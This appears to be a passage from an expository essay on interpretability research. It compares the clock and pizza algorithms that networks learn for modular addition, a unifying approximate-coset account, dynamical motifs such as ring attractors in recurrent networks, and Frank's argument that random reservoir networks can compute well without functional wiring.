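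The pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers face each other across the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no direction. More generally, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers, and so does the network's score for the correct answer. Let w = 2πk/59, where k sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found these contrasts between one typical network of each type:

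| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score for candidate c | cos(w(a + b − c)) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| × cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Similarity of the score's response to changes in each input | 33% | 99% |
| Independence of the correct score from a − b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using three circles only | 100% | 91.4% |

A pizza network compensates for its weakness by using several circles with different spacings. The pizza network in the table mainly used k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the circle with k = 17 contributes a factor of only 0.03, because the numbers are almost opposite each other on that circle. The other circles contribute 0.53 and 0.34, so the network can still pick the correct answer. With a single circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%.

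The doubling step relies on the absolute value again. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and each absolute value takes two ReLU units. Zhong and colleagues found more complicated versions in trained networks and checked the step only by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes (2024)* examined it in detail and found, as Wu and colleagues summarize the result, that the ReLU units approximate an integral. Suppose many units have preferred angles φ spread evenly around the circle, and each unit's output has weight cos 2φ. Adding them up approximates

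∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos 2t

with φ running once around the circle. A pool of simple units can therefore double an angle, even though no single unit does.

The architecture largely determined which algorithm appeared. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input, from constant attention to ordinary attention. Networks with nearly constant attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm, and those with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks required more attention to make it. They explain that a wider network has stronger linear layers, which favour the pizza, while attention supplies the multiplication that the clock needs. This finding works as a middle-level generalization because it identifies conditions under which each algorithm appears. But many networks used neither algorithm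 in a clean form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so a network cannot use exact remainders. They argue that each neuron instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on a circle with a particular spacing, and the network finds the answer where the sets from several circles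 overlap.

Their theory also predicts how many circles a network needs. Suppose a network adding numbers up to n uses m randomly chosen spacings. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of one half and a margin of a tenth, four circles are enough when n is 59, and eight when n is 5,900. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of circles in trained networks grew logarithmically with n, as this predicts. However, networks with one hidden layer that receive the numbers in raw form use every possible spacing (29 for n = 59). Networks that learn their own embeddings or have more layers use far fewer.

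The broader template has replaced two separate accounts with one, and it makes predictions that McCracken and colleagues checked. But it leaves out something that the narrower accounts explain. Someone who knew only that a network intersects approximate cosets would not know that a pizza network is least reliable on numbers that face each other across its main circles. The pizza description is better for predicting a network's errors, while the broader template is better for predicting how many circles a new network will have. The better level therefore depends on the purpose, which agrees with Mitchell's view of generalizations.

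### Patterns of activity over time

The networks in both families of experiments compute their answer in one forward pass. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back in as input at the next time step, so it can retain information and delay its response, as a cell can. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo trained each recurrent network on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a direction and then moving towards or away from it.

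Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for a recurring pattern of activity over time that performs a particular computation. It is a different idea from a circuit motif, because it describes how the network's state moves and leaves the wiring open. One example is the ring attractor, a circle of states that can store a direction. A simple version has a distance r from the centre and an angle θ:

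dr/dt = r(1 − r), dθ/dt = 0

If an input sets the network to a distance of 0.5 and an angle of 70°, the distance grows to 1 and stays there, while the angle remains at 70°. The network corrects disturbances in distance and stores the memory in the angle. Driscoll and colleagues found that networks reused the same ring attractor for tasks that required remembering a direction. Other motifs included decision boundaries and rotations. After learning some tasks, networks could learn new ones quickly by reconfiguring motifs they already had.

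The motifs were visible in individual units only in some network designs. In networks whose units could take only positive values, each motif belonged to a cluster of units, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that used its motif. Neurons in the brain have a similar restriction, since they cannot fire at negative rates, but many artificial networks do not. A search of a network's wiring could therefore miss motifs that are present in its activity.

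A 2025 study by Ann Huang, Kanaka Rajan and colleagues supports looking for motifs in activity. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks and found that harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more alike but their weights less alike. Two networks can therefore share a dynamical motif even if their weights have little in common, which makes it harder to find shared motifs by counting connections.

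There is also evidence from animals. In 2025 Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues reported recordings from monkeys that switched between three related tasks. The monkeys' brains used the same patterns of neural activity in different tasks to represent what the animals saw and how they should respond, and combined these patterns differently in each task.

Reuse in these experiments partly reflects how researchers chose the tasks. Driscoll and colleagues' 15 tasks share components such as remembering, deciding and reversing a direction, and researchers designed the monkeys' tasks to share parts. A network trained on tasks with nothing in common might reuse much less. The result is best read as a conditional generalization that networks tend to reuse dynamics for the parts their tasks share. This generalization covers many tasks within a network and leads to a prediction about learning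 speed, which Driscoll and colleagues tested.

### When the wiring hardly matters

A network can compute something useful without any functional wiring pattern, as an example from evolutionary biology shows. *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) compares circuits in cells with circuits from machine learning. It starts with reservoir networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections. Signals circulate in the network, so its state at any moment holds a trace of recent inputs. Training adjusts only how the output is computed from this state.

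Frank's example is a network of 20 nodes with about 40% of the possible connections present. Its input is the sum of three waves of different frequencies, and it has to predict that input two time units ahead. A readout that used seven nodes followed the signal closely, and one that used all 20 was nearly perfect. A network of this size and density would contain about 440 feedforward loops by chance, counting those within denser patterns. A different random network would have different loops and could do the same job.

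Frank concludes that the individual nodes and connections in such a network may be nearly uncorrelated with what the whole circuit does, and that trying to explain the circuit's function by starting from its smallest parts may sometimes fail. He suggests that cells could use networks of this kind, because evolution could adapt the response to a signal without first building precise wiring. If so, some patterns that biologists find in gene networks might have no function of their own, even where the whole network is useful.

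Reservoirs are an extreme case because training doesn't change their connections. In InceptionV1 and the group-operation networks, training adjusts every weight, and removing the neurons researchers identified as important destroys performance. Selection can likewise change each connection in a gene network. Still, the reservoir example suggests that motif researchers should state the condition that training or selection acted on the connections themselves.

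Frank also notes that no well-developed theory predicts how biological and machine-learned circuits should differ. He proposes working inductively, by comparing how the two kinds of system solve the same problem, such as reducing many inputs to a few or detecting an unusual event. Research on circuit motifs has proceeded roughly this way since 2020. For group operations, researchers can now use a theory to derive the family of solutions and partly explain which members appear, but the theory applies to small networks whose task is a complete table of known answers.
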